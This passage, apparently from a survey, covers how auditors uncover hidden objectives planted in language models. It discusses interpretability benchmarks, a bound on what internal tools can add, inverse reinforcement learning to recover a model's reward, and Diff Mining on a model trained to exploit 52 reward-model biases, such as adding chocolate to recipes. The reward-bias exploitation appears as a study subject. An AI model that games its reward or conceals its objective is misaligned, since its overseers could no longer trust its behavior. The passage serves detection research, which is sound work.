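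When the model's explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internals. When they were false or missing, methods that measure how sensitive a decision is to each part of the input raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues think that many of the tools mainly show which facts are in the input rather than which ones the model uses to decide.

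They also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions seen so far, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor,

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about $Y$ once the auditor has everything else. If the tool adds 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), accuracy can rise by at most 5 points. If it only repeats what the auditor could already infer, it can't help at all.

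An auditor who could see a Pando model's decision on every possible input would not need to look inside the model, because those decisions define the rule. The benchmark therefore measures how much internal access helps when observations are scarce, not whether that access can distinguish two objectives that lead to the same behavior.

Results also vary with how researchers plant the behavior. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found large differences in what interpretability tools could reveal, even between models that showed the planted behavior equally strongly. A single planted model, like the one in the original game, is therefore a poor guide to how well a method works in general. *Would this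 change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviors carries over to ones that arise naturally.

### Inferring a language model's reward

Some researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning directly to language models. They train a model with a known reward, then try to recover that reward by comparing its responses with those of the model before training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, assume that training turns the original policy $\pi_0$ into a new one, $\pi_E$, according to

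$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) \propto \pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\tau$ the response, and $\beta$ a number that controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model puts chocolate in a soup recipe 3 percent of the time and the trained model 30 percent. Chocolate recipes have become 10 times as common and the others 0.72 times as common. The reward for chocolate is therefore higher by $\beta(\ln 10 - \ln 0.72)$, or about $2.6\beta$.

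Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change what the model learns to do, so one number remains undetermined for each prompt, as it does for each state in the count by Cao and colleagues. In practice, nobody can list all possible responses, so Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a group in which the others come from the original model. The network's scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards could explain the same difference between the two models.

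The earlier paper *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) describes two small models trained to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The rewards the researchers recovered correctly classified 84 and 89 percent of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic. But they recovered these rewards by comparing sentences already sorted into those two groups, and an auditor who doesn't know what a model was trained for wouldn't know to sort them that way. The researchers also found eight rewards that classified about equally well but differed in how strongly they penalized toxic text or favored harmless text.

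In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayes' rule to rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir did. They describe each response by a list of features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of those features. They also assume that the trained model's response usually has the higher reward in a pair. On a test of helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's response in about 73 percent of pairs.

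Bou and colleagues also processed their data in five rounds, using each round's result as the prior for the next. The final distribution over rewards was much narrower than the one from a single round, with similar accuracy, and they interpret this as less ambiguity about the reward. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data is processed all at once or in parts. If both versions used the same data, the extra certainty came from the approximation.

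A better test is to train a new model on the inferred reward. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by writing broken, repetitive text. Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluently and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the true reward. The later estimates were good enough to train a less toxic model, whether or not they matched the true reward elsewhere.

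Comparing a model with its earlier version can also help auditors find the planted objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that a model is more likely to produce than its earlier version was. For a model trained to exploit the 52 biases, the top words included "chocolate", "AI" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases. The word "AI" hints at what the biases have in common. An auditor would still have to work out that the model adds chocolate because of what it has learned about AI training, and then test that idea on a bias the model hasn't practiced.
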